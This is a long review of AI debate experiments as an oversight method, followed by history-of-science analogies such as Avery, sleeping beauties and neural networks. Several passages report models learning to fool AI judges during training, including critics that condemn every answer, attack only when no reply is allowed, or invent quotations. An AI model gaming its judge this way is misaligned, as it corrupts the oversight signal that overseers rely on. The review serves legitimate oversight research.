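Results from debate experiments have improved as models have become far more capable. The first experiments date from 2018 and 2019, but most of the evidence comes from 2022 onwards. The 2022 tests showed no benefit from debate. Later tests showed a benefit mainly when the judge couldn't see the evidence, and in 2026 several teams found one on problems the judge could read in full. But researchers changed the tasks, the judges and the rules over the same period, so stronger models may explain only part of the improvement.

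### Results before 2025

Most of the experiments from 2022 to 2024 used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but the judge sees only the parts of it that they quote. The judge is therefore like a non-expert who has to rely on two experts.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate in 2022 with people as debaters and judges. Debates of one or two turns didn't make the judges significantly more accurate. Michael's team had more success in 2023 with the skilled debaters from New York University, but not with GPT-4 as the debater. In early 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when AI models debated than under consultancy, and that accuracy rose as the debaters got better at winning. Under consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. Michael points out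 in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that Khan's AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which exaggerates the contrast. He, Arnesen and Rein therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their judge still became more accurate as the debaters improved.

The benefit shrank when judges could read the story themselves, so the debaters had helped partly by finding the right passages. Later in 2024, a Google DeepMind team also led by Kenton tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic questions that the judge could see in full. Debate still beat consultancy, but judges who answered alone did about as well as those who saw a debate, or only slightly worse.

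GPT-4 failed as a debater in 2023, but a few months later Khan's team used a version of it as one of their debaters. The team wrote better prompts and had the models draft several arguments and submit the most persuasive. Much of the first big improvement in AI debate therefore came from using existing models more skilfully.

### Gains in three pairs out of five

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One copy of the stronger model solved the problem and defended its solution, and a second copy criticised it. Under consultancy, the judge heard only the defence.

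Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. A judge that approves everything gets a low score, even if most of the answers are right. The percentages below show what share of the problems each model could solve alone.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
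| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) |

The debater's lead over its judge in solving problems doesn't explain which pairs benefited from debate. The larger Qwen debater led its judge by 8.5 points, and debate helped a great deal. The gpt-oss debater had almost the same lead, and the smaller Qwen debater led by 13 points, but debate didn't help either judge.

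The *critic-judge gap* fits the results better. It is the critic's score at telling correct answers from wrong ones, minus the judge's score when it sees only the answer. Of the two unsuccessful pairs, the gpt-oss pair had a slightly negative gap and the smaller Qwen pair had a gap of only 0.7 points. In the three successful pairs, the critic scored clearly higher than the judge, and hearing from the critic brought the judge's score to within three points of the critic's. Every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two that didn't help, so that advantage alone wasn't enough. The judge also has to check what the critic says, which the judges in both unsuccessful pairs often failed to do.

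In the successful pairs, debate cut the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. That would matter in training, where approving a wrong answer rewards the model for bad work. A second consultant didn't provide the same benefit on the programming problems, where it made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one less accurate.

The gain in the table depended on the judge's strength. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a stronger judge, the 122B model itself, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score under debate hardly changed, but the score under consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5 because the stronger judge could find more errors by itself. If judges improve as fast as debaters, the benefit of debate may shrink even if the debates remain just as good.

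The gain also fell to 7.3 points, about half the original figure, when the judge was given a simpler prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the model's defence of its own answer and to work through an example independently, which led the smaller judge to reject correct answers under consultancy. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more robust. They didn't rerun the logic puzzles with the simpler prompt, so those gains may be too high as well.

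A reader of the team's post about this work objected that the format was "just a scaffolded grader". In it, the critic may agree with the answer, and both sides can win. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it isn't adversarial debate. Their results show that a weak judge can use a competent second opinion, but not that the judge will reach the right answer when one side is trying to mislead it, the claim on which the theory of debate depends.

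### Training models through debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, but in most later experiments researchers only prompted existing models to argue. Kenton and colleagues published the strongest training result in August 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon scored higher than the judge.

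The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when it was trained on the judge's verdicts alone and at 74.7% with debate. It reached 77.3% when trained on the true answers, which developers wouldn't have for the tasks where they most need oversight. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between judge-only training and training on true answers.

A two-point gain is small, and the evidence for its size is limited. The team combined three runs without debate and four with it, but did only one run with true answers. The team also warns that its calculation overstates the certainty of the result, because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

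After the peak, accuracy without debate fell as the model learned to fool the judge. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. These later results matter more than the peak because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with two simpler methods. In one, the judge saw two solutions and was asked which was better. In the other, the model wrote its solution in short numbered steps. Both did worse than the judge alone. In another test, the team told the model to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, with or without debate. The team says this is a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct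 than one that was only following a prompt.

Training didn't make the critic honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for defeating them, and late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations. The word limit stopped it from dominating the debates but also kept it from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think a critic without some such restriction will learn to exploit the judge by default.

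That happened in a smaller experiment the same year. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on easier mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. The model's solutions became more accurate than under consultancy, though less accurate than when it was trained with true answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it would agree with the solution in the first and attack it in the second, when the other side could no longer reply.

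Using a stronger judge slowed the exploitation of the judge but didn't stop it. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and let it speak last, and they expect other models to behave similarly. The improvement in the solutions is tentative, because they report only one random seed and say they put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. The exploitation, however, appeared with both judges, and is consistent with what Google DeepMind saw before it limited how much the critic could write.

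Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing any model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. An open model judged the debates. This let the group select the solutions most likely to win, or the critiques most likely to defeat them, and measure the effect on accuracy. Generating the debates cost about $500 per question, so the main results cover only 28 questions.

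On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest made the answers less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this, but selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks. Google DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest that improving the critic does matter during training, since a critic that stayed fixed while the other side learned did no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because a model in training has many thousands of attempts to find arguments that a fixed critic misses, whereas Arcadia could only choose among 50 existing solutions. Arcadia itself suggests that it may not have pushed the solver hard enough for a better critic to matter.

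### People and AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues asked whether debate can change a judge's mind for the better. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements for three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose between the statements before and after the debate.

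The study's 507 human judgements are split across five conditions. The main result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from the condition in which each person read one debate and judged it alone. When people questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate probably helped, but the 16-point gain likely overstates how much. The group started below chance, so random guessing would have raised it to 50%. Three other groups also read debates, although one judged a related claim the second time. All three started near 50% and had gained between 4 and 11 points before any discussion with other judges, though none of these gains was statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple tests.

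AI judges read the same debates, and the results were mixed. In one set of tests, the judges relied on what they already knew. In another, Carro and colleagues instructed half of the judges to hold a true belief about the subject and half to hold a false one, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%.

| Judge | Own knowledge, before and after debate | Instructed beliefs, before and after debate |
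|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Newer judges seem to do better in the left-hand results, where GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gained while the older models from the same companies did not. But with instructed beliefs, the older models gained far more. Newer models may follow the instruction to hold a belief more strictly, in which case the test measures obedience as much as judgement. The smallest judges did badly with or without instructed beliefs. Even without one, the score of Gemma 3, which has four billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates.

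An earlier experiment also suggests that a judge's ability affects how it uses advice. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had two AI judges assess statements about Covid and climate change. GPT-4o did better with a strong consultant and worse with a weak one, while a much smaller Qwen model was swayed about equally by both. Both judges were steadier under debate, but GPT-4o's accuracy still depended partly on whether the correct side spoke first.

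### How long a debate can last

Irving told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that models "can't get beyond a couple of turns" of adversarial argument. Most of the published results fit this remark, because nearly all of the benefit from debate comes from the first critique.

When Elasky and colleagues removed every speech after the critic's opening statement, the judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. In the DeepMind experiments, a rebuttal helped only when the judge was unusually weak. Arcadia found that rebuttals made answers more accurate on programming problems and logic puzzles but less accurate on formal mathematical proofs. On the proofs, giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

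More turns can also reduce accuracy. *MADRAG* (2026) describes an essay-marking system in which one model argues for an essay's merits, another criticises it and a judge assigns the mark. Adding a second round of argument made the marks much less accurate. *MADRAG* attributes this to longer exchanges, which drift off topic and contradict themselves, confusing the judge.

Other researchers have measured longer exchanges in a different kind of debate, where several models read each other's answers and revise their own. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that in a pilot test on 50 difficult science questions, most of the improvement came within four rounds. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that accuracy on legal questions gradually fell as discussions continued, perhaps because the models persuaded each other to abandon sound reasoning. These models were not trying to persuade a judge, so the results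 are only indirect evidence about debate as an oversight method, but they show that current models often gain little from continuing to argue.

Debates may stay short because of the tasks as well as the models' weakness. If a programming solution fails on a particular input, a critic can name the input in one sentence and the judge can check it, which ends the debate. In the earlier example of a disputed sum, by contrast, the judge needed ten exchanges to get from 1,024 numbers down to one. Few of the tasks in these experiments require that kind of narrowing, so most debates would stay short even with much better debaters.

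None of these experiments tested the long debates that the theory describes, so Irving has a fair reason to discount the present evidence. But his expectation that stronger models will sustain such debates is also untested, because none of them compared how many useful turns older and newer models can manage on the same task.

### How much stronger models explain

The best evidence on capability comes from experiments that changed the debaters and kept the task and judge the same. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, and that the most persuasive debaters had the largest advantage when they argued for the right answer. This is close to a direct test of the sceptics' claim that skill helps both sides equally, and the results contradict that claim. But the judges in that experiment couldn't see the story being debated.

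When no evidence is hidden from the judge, the direct comparisons show at most a small benefit from stronger debaters. DeepMind's 2024 experiments repeated the comparison on questions the judge could see in full. Debaters still found the right answer easier to defend, but this advantage didn't clearly grow as they became more persuasive, and stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy only modestly. In the later study by Engels and colleagues, stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge.

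The 2026 results look better, but they don't isolate the effect of capability. The three pairs that benefited in the study by Elasky and colleagues were also the most capable, as supporters would predict. On programming problems, the larger Qwen pair succeeded where the smaller one failed, but the judge changed along with the debater. Both logic pairs succeeded, and the logic puzzles were much harder for the judges than the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to separate the effect of the critic-judge gap from that of general capability or task difficulty.

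The team also had to search for suitable tasks. Elasky and colleagues explain that their models had nearly mastered several older benchmarks, including the original ARC-AGI puzzles. The team abandoned other benchmarks because too many of the labels were wrong. A judge that needs no help can't benefit from debate, and wrong labels can hide a real benefit. Better tasks would therefore have improved the results even with the same models.

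The Google DeepMind experiment trained the debaters, and most of the benefit appeared only as training went on. It used a single debating model, so it can't show whether a stronger one would gain more. Guan and Hou had earlier failed to train a much weaker model, with one billion parameters, on a different form of debate, but the model's limited capability may not be the reason. They ran at most 100 rounds of training and updated the model that makes the arguments only once every five rounds. That gave it at most 20 updates, which might have been too few for any model to learn the game.

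Better judges may account for some of the progress too. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small models on school mathematics, with an AI judge and no debate. Wang tried judges of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on a model from the same family with half a billion. Late in training, the smallest judge accepted almost all the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. The middle judge accepted about 82% of such answers, and the largest about 37%.

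Two other judges from different model families, each with seven or eight billion parameters, accepted about 67% and 85%, so size wasn't the only factor. Across twelve combinations of model and judge, the judges that were initially better at recognising wrong answers ended up less badly fooled. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead over the model it supervised was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead. Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of its lead over the model. Nearly all the judges were also larger than the models they supervised, but debate is meant for the reverse situation.

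If Wang's result holds for debate, some of the apparent progress in debating comes from better judging. That would give funders who expect AI models to judge more reason for optimism than those who expect people to judge, because people won't improve with each new generation of models. However, the experiment with the 122B judge shows that a better judge also needs debate less.

Stronger models have probably helped debate on balance, mainly by acting as critics that can find errors the judge would miss. But debate has not improved steadily with general capability. The benefit can disappear when the judge improves too, and badly chosen rules can cancel it out.

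### One set of rules, several generations of models

A direct test would keep the tasks, rules, prompts and scoring the same and change only the models. Researchers could take four successive model generations from one developer and have each one debate the same problems in front of the same judge. For comparison, the judge would also assess each model's answers without a critic, and again after the model had defended them alone.

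The researchers could then repeat the judging with each of the four generations as the judge. This would separate the effect of better debaters from the effect of better judges, which studies so far have mostly mixed together. They could reuse the same debate transcripts, as Elasky and colleagues did when they changed the judge. Open models would suit the experiment best, because companies tend to withdraw old versions of the models they host.

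Choosing the problems would be the hardest part. If they are easy enough for the oldest model to discuss sensibly, the newest judge may not need any help. The set would have to cover a wide range of difficulty, with carefully checked answers, and the researchers would have to report results for each level separately. Some problems should also need a long chain of objections, to test whether newer models sustain longer debates.

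The set would also have to be large. With nearly 1,000 programming problems, Elasky and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about three to five points. They would have needed roughly three to five times as many to detect a two-point gain, the size that Google DeepMind found in training.

Human judges would provide a fixed standard for comparing generations of models, but they would be expensive. Suppose people judged correctly 55% of the time after debates between older models and 60% of the time after debates between newer ones. Researchers would need about 1,500 judgements per generation to have a good chance of detecting that difference, while Carro and colleagues collected 507 in total.

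In some of the debates, the researchers should assign one model the right answer and an equally strong model the wrong one. Supporters of debate expect the model arguing for the right answer to win more often with each generation. If its win rate stayed the same, models would be improving equally at honest and dishonest argument, as sceptics suspect. If it fell, stronger models would be misleading the judge more often.

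Prompted debates might not show how models behave once training rewards them for winning, so at least two of the generations would also need training. Both would need the same amount of training and the same opportunity to have their rules adjusted. A 150-word limit that restrains one critic might still let a more persuasive one exploit the judge. Debate would then appear to get worse as models became more capable, when the only problem was the word limit.

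## What the history of science shows about ideas that came too early

Until someone runs that experiment, funders have to judge debate partly by precedent. Scientists have ignored or given up on many ideas that later turned out to be right, and supporters of debate hope it will be another. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent made the best-known attempt to say what such ideas have in common. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), he called a discovery premature when no "series of simple logical steps" connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge.

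### Avery's experiment on DNA

Stent's main example was an experiment that Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty published in 1944. They worked with a bacterium that causes pneumonia. The dangerous strain has a protective capsule, which a fairly harmless mutant strain can no longer make. When they added an extract of the dangerous strain to the harmless one, some of the harmless bacteria started making capsules again. Avery's team purified the extract and identified the active substance as DNA, which suggested that genes are made of DNA.

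According to Stent, geneticists knew about Avery's result and didn't distrust it, but they couldn't build on it. Chemists at the time believed that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order, and a molecule that repetitive couldn't carry genetic information. In 1950, when leading geneticists wrote essays on the first fifty years of their field, only one discussed Avery's result at any length.

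Around that time Erwin Chargaff showed that the proportions of the four units differ between species, so their order could differ too. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase studied a virus that infects bacteria. At least 80% of its DNA entered the bacterium, and at least 80% of its protein stayed outside. Geneticists accepted almost at once that genes are made of DNA. Yet by these figures up to a fifth of the protein could have entered too, while Avery's critics had worried about traces of protein in his samples. The new experiment was hardly cleaner than the old one, so Stent is probably right that the new chemistry did much to change geneticists' minds.

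Stent didn't blame the geneticists. He quoted the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose 1914–16 theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces also came too early. It clashed with what physicists had just learned about electrical forces, and became plausible only in the 1930s, when they had a better account of the forces between molecules. Polanyi thought his colleagues had been right to reject it. He argued that scientists need a shared view of how the world works and have to presume that evidence against that view is mistaken.

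Stent applied the same reasoning to claims from his own time. Some psychologists had reported that an untrained animal could acquire a trained animal's memories from an injection of its tissue. Few neurophysiologists tried to check this, and Stent thought they had good reason, because even a true result would not have connected to anything they knew about the brain. He also said the experiments were hard to repeat and might well be wrong. A premature claim in his sense can therefore be false, and a funder has no reason to expect a claim to be vindicated just because it is premature.

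### Objections to Stent

Some geneticists denied that their field had neglected Avery. A few months before Stent's article appeared, Lederberg (1972), in *Reply to H. V. Wyatt*, recalled presenting evidence in 1946 that bacteria can exchange genes. His audience kept asking whether he had just seen Avery's effect again. Lederberg's first laboratory project had been a failed, unpublished attempt to produce that effect in a mould, but it led him to the method he used to discover gene exchange in bacteria. He thought geneticists sometimes left Avery out of their citations because everybody already knew the work.

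Glass, who had also been at the 1946 meeting, recalled great interest in Avery's result in *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity* (1974). People hesitated to accept it because they couldn't rule out that a single gene made of protein had survived in the extract. They also doubted that the result applied beyond one trait of one bacterium. By 1951 researchers had transferred other traits and found the effect in other species. Glass thought eight years was fast for overturning such a basic belief. He did accept Stent's criterion for three older cases in genetics, including Gregor Mendel's work on peas, which biologists neglected for 35 years.

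Thirty years after Stent's article, the public health researcher Ernest Hook collected responses to it from scientists, historians and philosophers in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (2002). They didn't reach agreement. One difficulty is that accepted knowledge differs from field to field. Hook's own chapter is about the chemist Ida Noddack, who suggested in 1934 that Enrico Fermi might have split the uranium nucleus when he thought he had made elements heavier than uranium. Her point made sense as chemistry, but physicists knew of no way for a nucleus to break into large pieces, and they ignored her until other chemists found the pieces in 1938.

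Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, describes a similar split over Avery's work. Microbiologists quickly repeated it in other bacteria, while protein chemists suspected contamination. Most geneticists studied larger organisms and didn't know enough biochemistry to judge who was right. So a discovery can be premature for one group of scientists and immediately useful to another, and a funder who consults only one group may be misled.

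Another chapter of the 2002 book concerns Barbara McClintock, who found that some genes in maize move around and theorized that these movements control how the plant develops. Biologists later found moving genes in many organisms, and she won a Nobel Prize in 1983, but by then they had discarded her theory of control. People who cite her as proof that neglected scientists are eventually vindicated tend to treat the discovery and the theory as one. If AI-written critiques became standard while the rest of debate failed, people could similarly conclude that debate as a whole had been vindicated.

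Hook still thinks Stent and Polanyi were right that scientists should usually ignore premature claims. He mentions a few that succeeded, such as the proposal that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and several that didn't, such as cold fusion. He advises anyone with a premature idea to connect it to something the field already accepts.

### Discoveries that could have come sooner

Scientists can also make a discovery later than they could have. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, call a discovery postmature if earlier scientists had the methods to make it and could have understood it and seen why it mattered. Their example is Lederberg's own discovery that bacteria exchange genes. They think the experiment was technically possible by 1908, but Lederberg and Edward Tatum didn't do it until 1946.

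Nobody looked for another way that bacteria might reproduce because everybody assumed they only divide. Bacteriologists classified them as "fission fungi". Research on bacterial variation also had a bad reputation, because reported cases had often turned out to come from contaminated samples. Bacteriologists were busy with disease and geneticists studied larger organisms, so neither group took up the question.

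Zuckerman and Lederberg also explain why Lederberg and Tatum could risk trying the experiment. The technique worked on only about 5% of strains of the bacterium they used, so a negative result would have proved little. But Lederberg was a medical student who didn't need a publishable thesis, and Tatum had plenty of other projects, so neither had much to lose. A researcher who needed a result to keep a job would have been sensible to avoid the experiment. It succeeded within about two months of Lederberg's arrival in Tatum's laboratory.

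Some work on debate may be postmature too. The OpenAI team discovered obfuscated arguments using only human debaters, so someone could have run such debates decades earlier. A funder who hears that a method must wait for better models should therefore ask which parts of the method need them.

### No link, or no tool

Stent's criterion describes ideas that scientists can't connect to what they already accept. Other ideas fit accepted knowledge but need a tool that nobody has built. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916 from a theory that physicists soon adopted, but no detector was sensitive enough to find them until 2015.

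Most capability-dependent methods lack a tool. Debate, for example, lacks debaters who can play well enough. Irving and colleagues' first paper on debate connected it to standard complexity theory, so a computer scientist can follow the reasoning from the rules of the game to the theorem. This weakens Stent's excuse for ignoring such work, because researchers can say what the tool must do and try to measure how far away it is.

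Debate also has a missing link. No accepted theory connects "honesty wins under perfect play" to "training will produce honest models", and nobody has shown that people judge arguments in the way the theorems assume. Stronger models would supply the tool but not necessarily this link. Funders can use this distinction to decide what to fund, since theory and small experiments can help to build a link, while a missing tool may require expensive engineering.

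### Papers that wake up late

Citation records give a rough idea of how often neglected work recovers, which case histories can't show. Researchers call a paper a *sleeping beauty* if others rarely cite it for years and then suddenly cite it heavily. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) reports a search for them among 22.4 million papers from more than a century of natural and social science.

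Earlier studies had chosen a minimum length of sleep and a minimum number of later citations, so their counts depended on those choices. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a "beauty coefficient":

*B* = Σ (*ℓ*<sub>t</sub> − *c*<sub>t</sub>) / max(1, *c*<sub>t</sub>).

Here *c*<sub>t</sub> is the number of citations a paper receives in year *t* after publication. The straight line *ℓ*<sub>t</sub> rises from the paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its peak year, and the sum covers all the years up to that peak. A paper scores highly if its citations stay far below the line for a long time and then jump.

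Suppose a paper has no citations for ten years and then gets 20 in year 10. The line rises by two a year, and *B* is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. If the 20 citations came in year 20 instead, *B* would be 190. If the paper had received five citations a year from year 1 to year 9, *B* would be 9, because dividing by *c*<sub>t</sub> lowers the score of a paper with early citations. A paper whose citations grew steadily would score zero.

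The highest score for delayed recognition, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, which began to be widely cited in 2002. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide began to be widely cited in 2007, when many researchers wanted to make graphene from it. The list also includes Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline, so another field had often developed a use for the old result.

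Ke and colleagues found that scores ran continuously from very low to very high, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. They concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. High scores are still uncommon, though, with only the top 1% of papers scoring about 33 or more. The imaginary paper that slept for ten years would be well inside that group.

*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) counts a paper as asleep if it averaged at most one citation a year for its first five years, and as awake if it then received at least five a year for the next five. Of the medical papers from 1980 to 2007 that slept, about 4.28 million never woke and 5,247 did, or roughly one in 800. Among papers from 1998 to 2002, 1,568 woke after sleeping for five years and 194 after sleeping for ten.

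These figures are a poor guide to the chances of a method like debate. Most little-cited papers are probably minor results, not promising ideas that lack a tool. Citations also measure use badly. As Lederberg said of Avery, scientists may stop citing work because it has become familiar, and many people used Pearson's method without citing his paper. Inventors may also use a result before scientists notice it. Van Raan and Winnink found that a growing share of sleeping beauties were cited in patents before scientists began citing them widely. Ke and colleagues left out about 12.8 million papers with no recorded citations, so their data can't show what share of all neglected papers is eventually recognized.

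### Four research programmes

Whole research programmes are closer to what funders are deciding about. The four below all needed something that didn't exist when they began, and two of them later got it.

| Programme | What it lacked | Who paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | A way to train several layers, then data and fast chips | The US Navy, Bell Labs, CIFAR and others | Success from 2012 |
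| Quantum error correction | Parts with low enough error rates | US defence and intelligence agencies, later companies such as Google | Larger codes reduced errors in 2024 |
| Fifth Generation | Software that could use its machines to reason about the world | Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry | Missed its main aims |
| Cyc | Enough hand-written knowledge to start learning by reading | A group of US companies, later government and business clients | Missed its main aim |

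#### Neural networks

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what a neural network with a single trained layer can do. For example, a single unit cannot switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit adds up the weights of the active inputs, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold *θ*. To switch on for either input alone, it needs *w*<sub>1</sub> > *θ* and *w*<sub>2</sub> > *θ*. To stay off when both inputs are off, it needs *θ* ≥ 0. But then *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2*θ* ≥ *θ*, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

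A second layer solves this problem, but researchers had no good way to train one. Minsky and Papert suspected, but did not claim to have proved, that work on networks with more layers would be sterile. Research on neural networks shrank, although historians disagree about how much of the decline the book caused. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which trains all the layers together. Paul Werbos had described the idea in his 1974 doctoral thesis, so some of the delay was postmature in Zuckerman and Lederberg's sense.

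By 1989 Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs had trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, and banks later used its successors to read cheques. A careful funder in the 1990s could therefore have known that the method worked on small images, but not that it would work on ordinary photographs. Rival methods often did as well with less trouble, and many researchers moved on to them.

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began supporting a small programme, led by Hinton, that brought together researchers who still believed in neural networks, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Their network's top five guesses missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained their network on 1.2 million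 labelled images in about six days, using two graphics chips designed for video games.

CIFAR's investment succeeded, but not quite in the way its researchers expected. Their best-known early idea was to train a network one layer at a time before showing it labelled examples, but the 2012 network didn't do this. It used backpropagation, a layout much like LeCun's from 1989, and newer training tricks. CIFAR's most useful contribution was probably to keep skilled people working together until the data and chips became available.

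Without that group, others might have revived neural networks a few years later, since the chips were on sale and the images were public. A delay of a few years would matter much more for an alignment method than in most fields if superintelligence is as close as Irving thinks.

#### Quantum error correction

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are so easily disturbed that long calculations go wrong unless the errors are corrected. In 1995 Peter Shor showed how to protect one qubit's information by spreading it over nine. Several groups then proved the threshold theorem. If the error rate of each operation is below a certain threshold, and the errors are not too closely linked, a large enough code can make a calculation as reliable as anyone wants. Above the threshold, a larger code makes the calculation less reliable, because its extra parts introduce more errors than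 the code removes.

For the *surface code*, which arranges qubits in a grid, the remaining error rate is roughly proportional to

(*p*/*p*<sub>th</sub>)^((*d*+1)/2),

where *p* is the error rate of the parts, *p*<sub>th</sub> is the threshold and *d* measures the size of the code. Increasing *d* by two multiplies the remaining errors by *p*/*p*<sub>th</sub>. With parts at half the threshold, each increase halves the errors. With parts at twice the threshold, each increase doubles them. An experimenter with the hardware of 2000 would have found that larger codes performed worse, and this would have been no evidence against the theory.

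Early estimates put the highest error rate that codes could tolerate somewhere between one error in a million operations and one in 10,000. By 2007, theorists had found codes that could tolerate nearly one in 100. They had made the required error rate at least 70 times easier to reach before any laboratory reached it, which is some of the best historical evidence for funding theory early.

Because they had a formula, researchers could also see how close they were. In 2023 Google's team reported an error rate of about 3.03% per correction cycle with a code of size 3 and 2.91% with size 5, so the larger code was barely better. In results from a better chip, published in December 2024, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the code size rose by two, reaching 0.143% at size 7. If this trend continued, an error rate of one in a million would need a code of size 27, or about 1,457 physical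 qubits for each reliable one.

That experiment only stored information and didn't calculate with it. In tests of a simpler code, the team also found bursts of linked errors about once an hour, which break one of the theorem's assumptions. Both hardware and theory have improved since. In 2025 Google's researchers reported that errors in another code, which makes some calculations easier, fell by a factor of 1.56 when the code's size increased from 3 to 5. The same year Craig Gidney estimated that a quantum computer could factor a number as long as RSA-2048 with fewer than a million noisy qubits. In 2019 he and Martin Ekerå had estimated that it would take 20 million.

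Debate resembles quantum error correction in that a modest improvement in accuracy at each step can change the likely outcome. In the example of the disputed sum, such an improvement turned the critic's likely defeat into likely victory. But nobody has derived a threshold for real debates. Without one, a bad result could mean that the models are slightly too weak for debate to work, or that no model will ever be good enough.

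#### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, hold conversations and translate between languages. It spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million). The planners expected these abilities to come from logic programs running on many processors at once. They aimed for 100 million to one billion logical inferences a second.

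The project built fast parallel machines, some with hundreds of processors, and roughly reached the lower end of its target. Its main problem was that nobody knew how to write logic programs that could interpret ordinary language or pictures, however fast the computer. Meanwhile, companies kept improving ordinary computers, which made specialized logic machines hard to justify.

The planners could have learned some of this earlier by asking what their programs would do with unlimited speed. Even on small problems, where speed hardly mattered, existing logic programs couldn't hold a normal conversation. The project left behind trained researchers, free software and useful work on parallel programming. It also alarmed other governments and companies into spending more on computing research, which led to an American research consortium called MCC, where Cyc began.

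#### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense. His staff used a logical language to write down facts people rarely state, such as "a person can't be in two places at once", so that a program could use them. Lenat expected that after about ten years Cyc would contain enough facts to read ordinary text and learn most of the rest itself.

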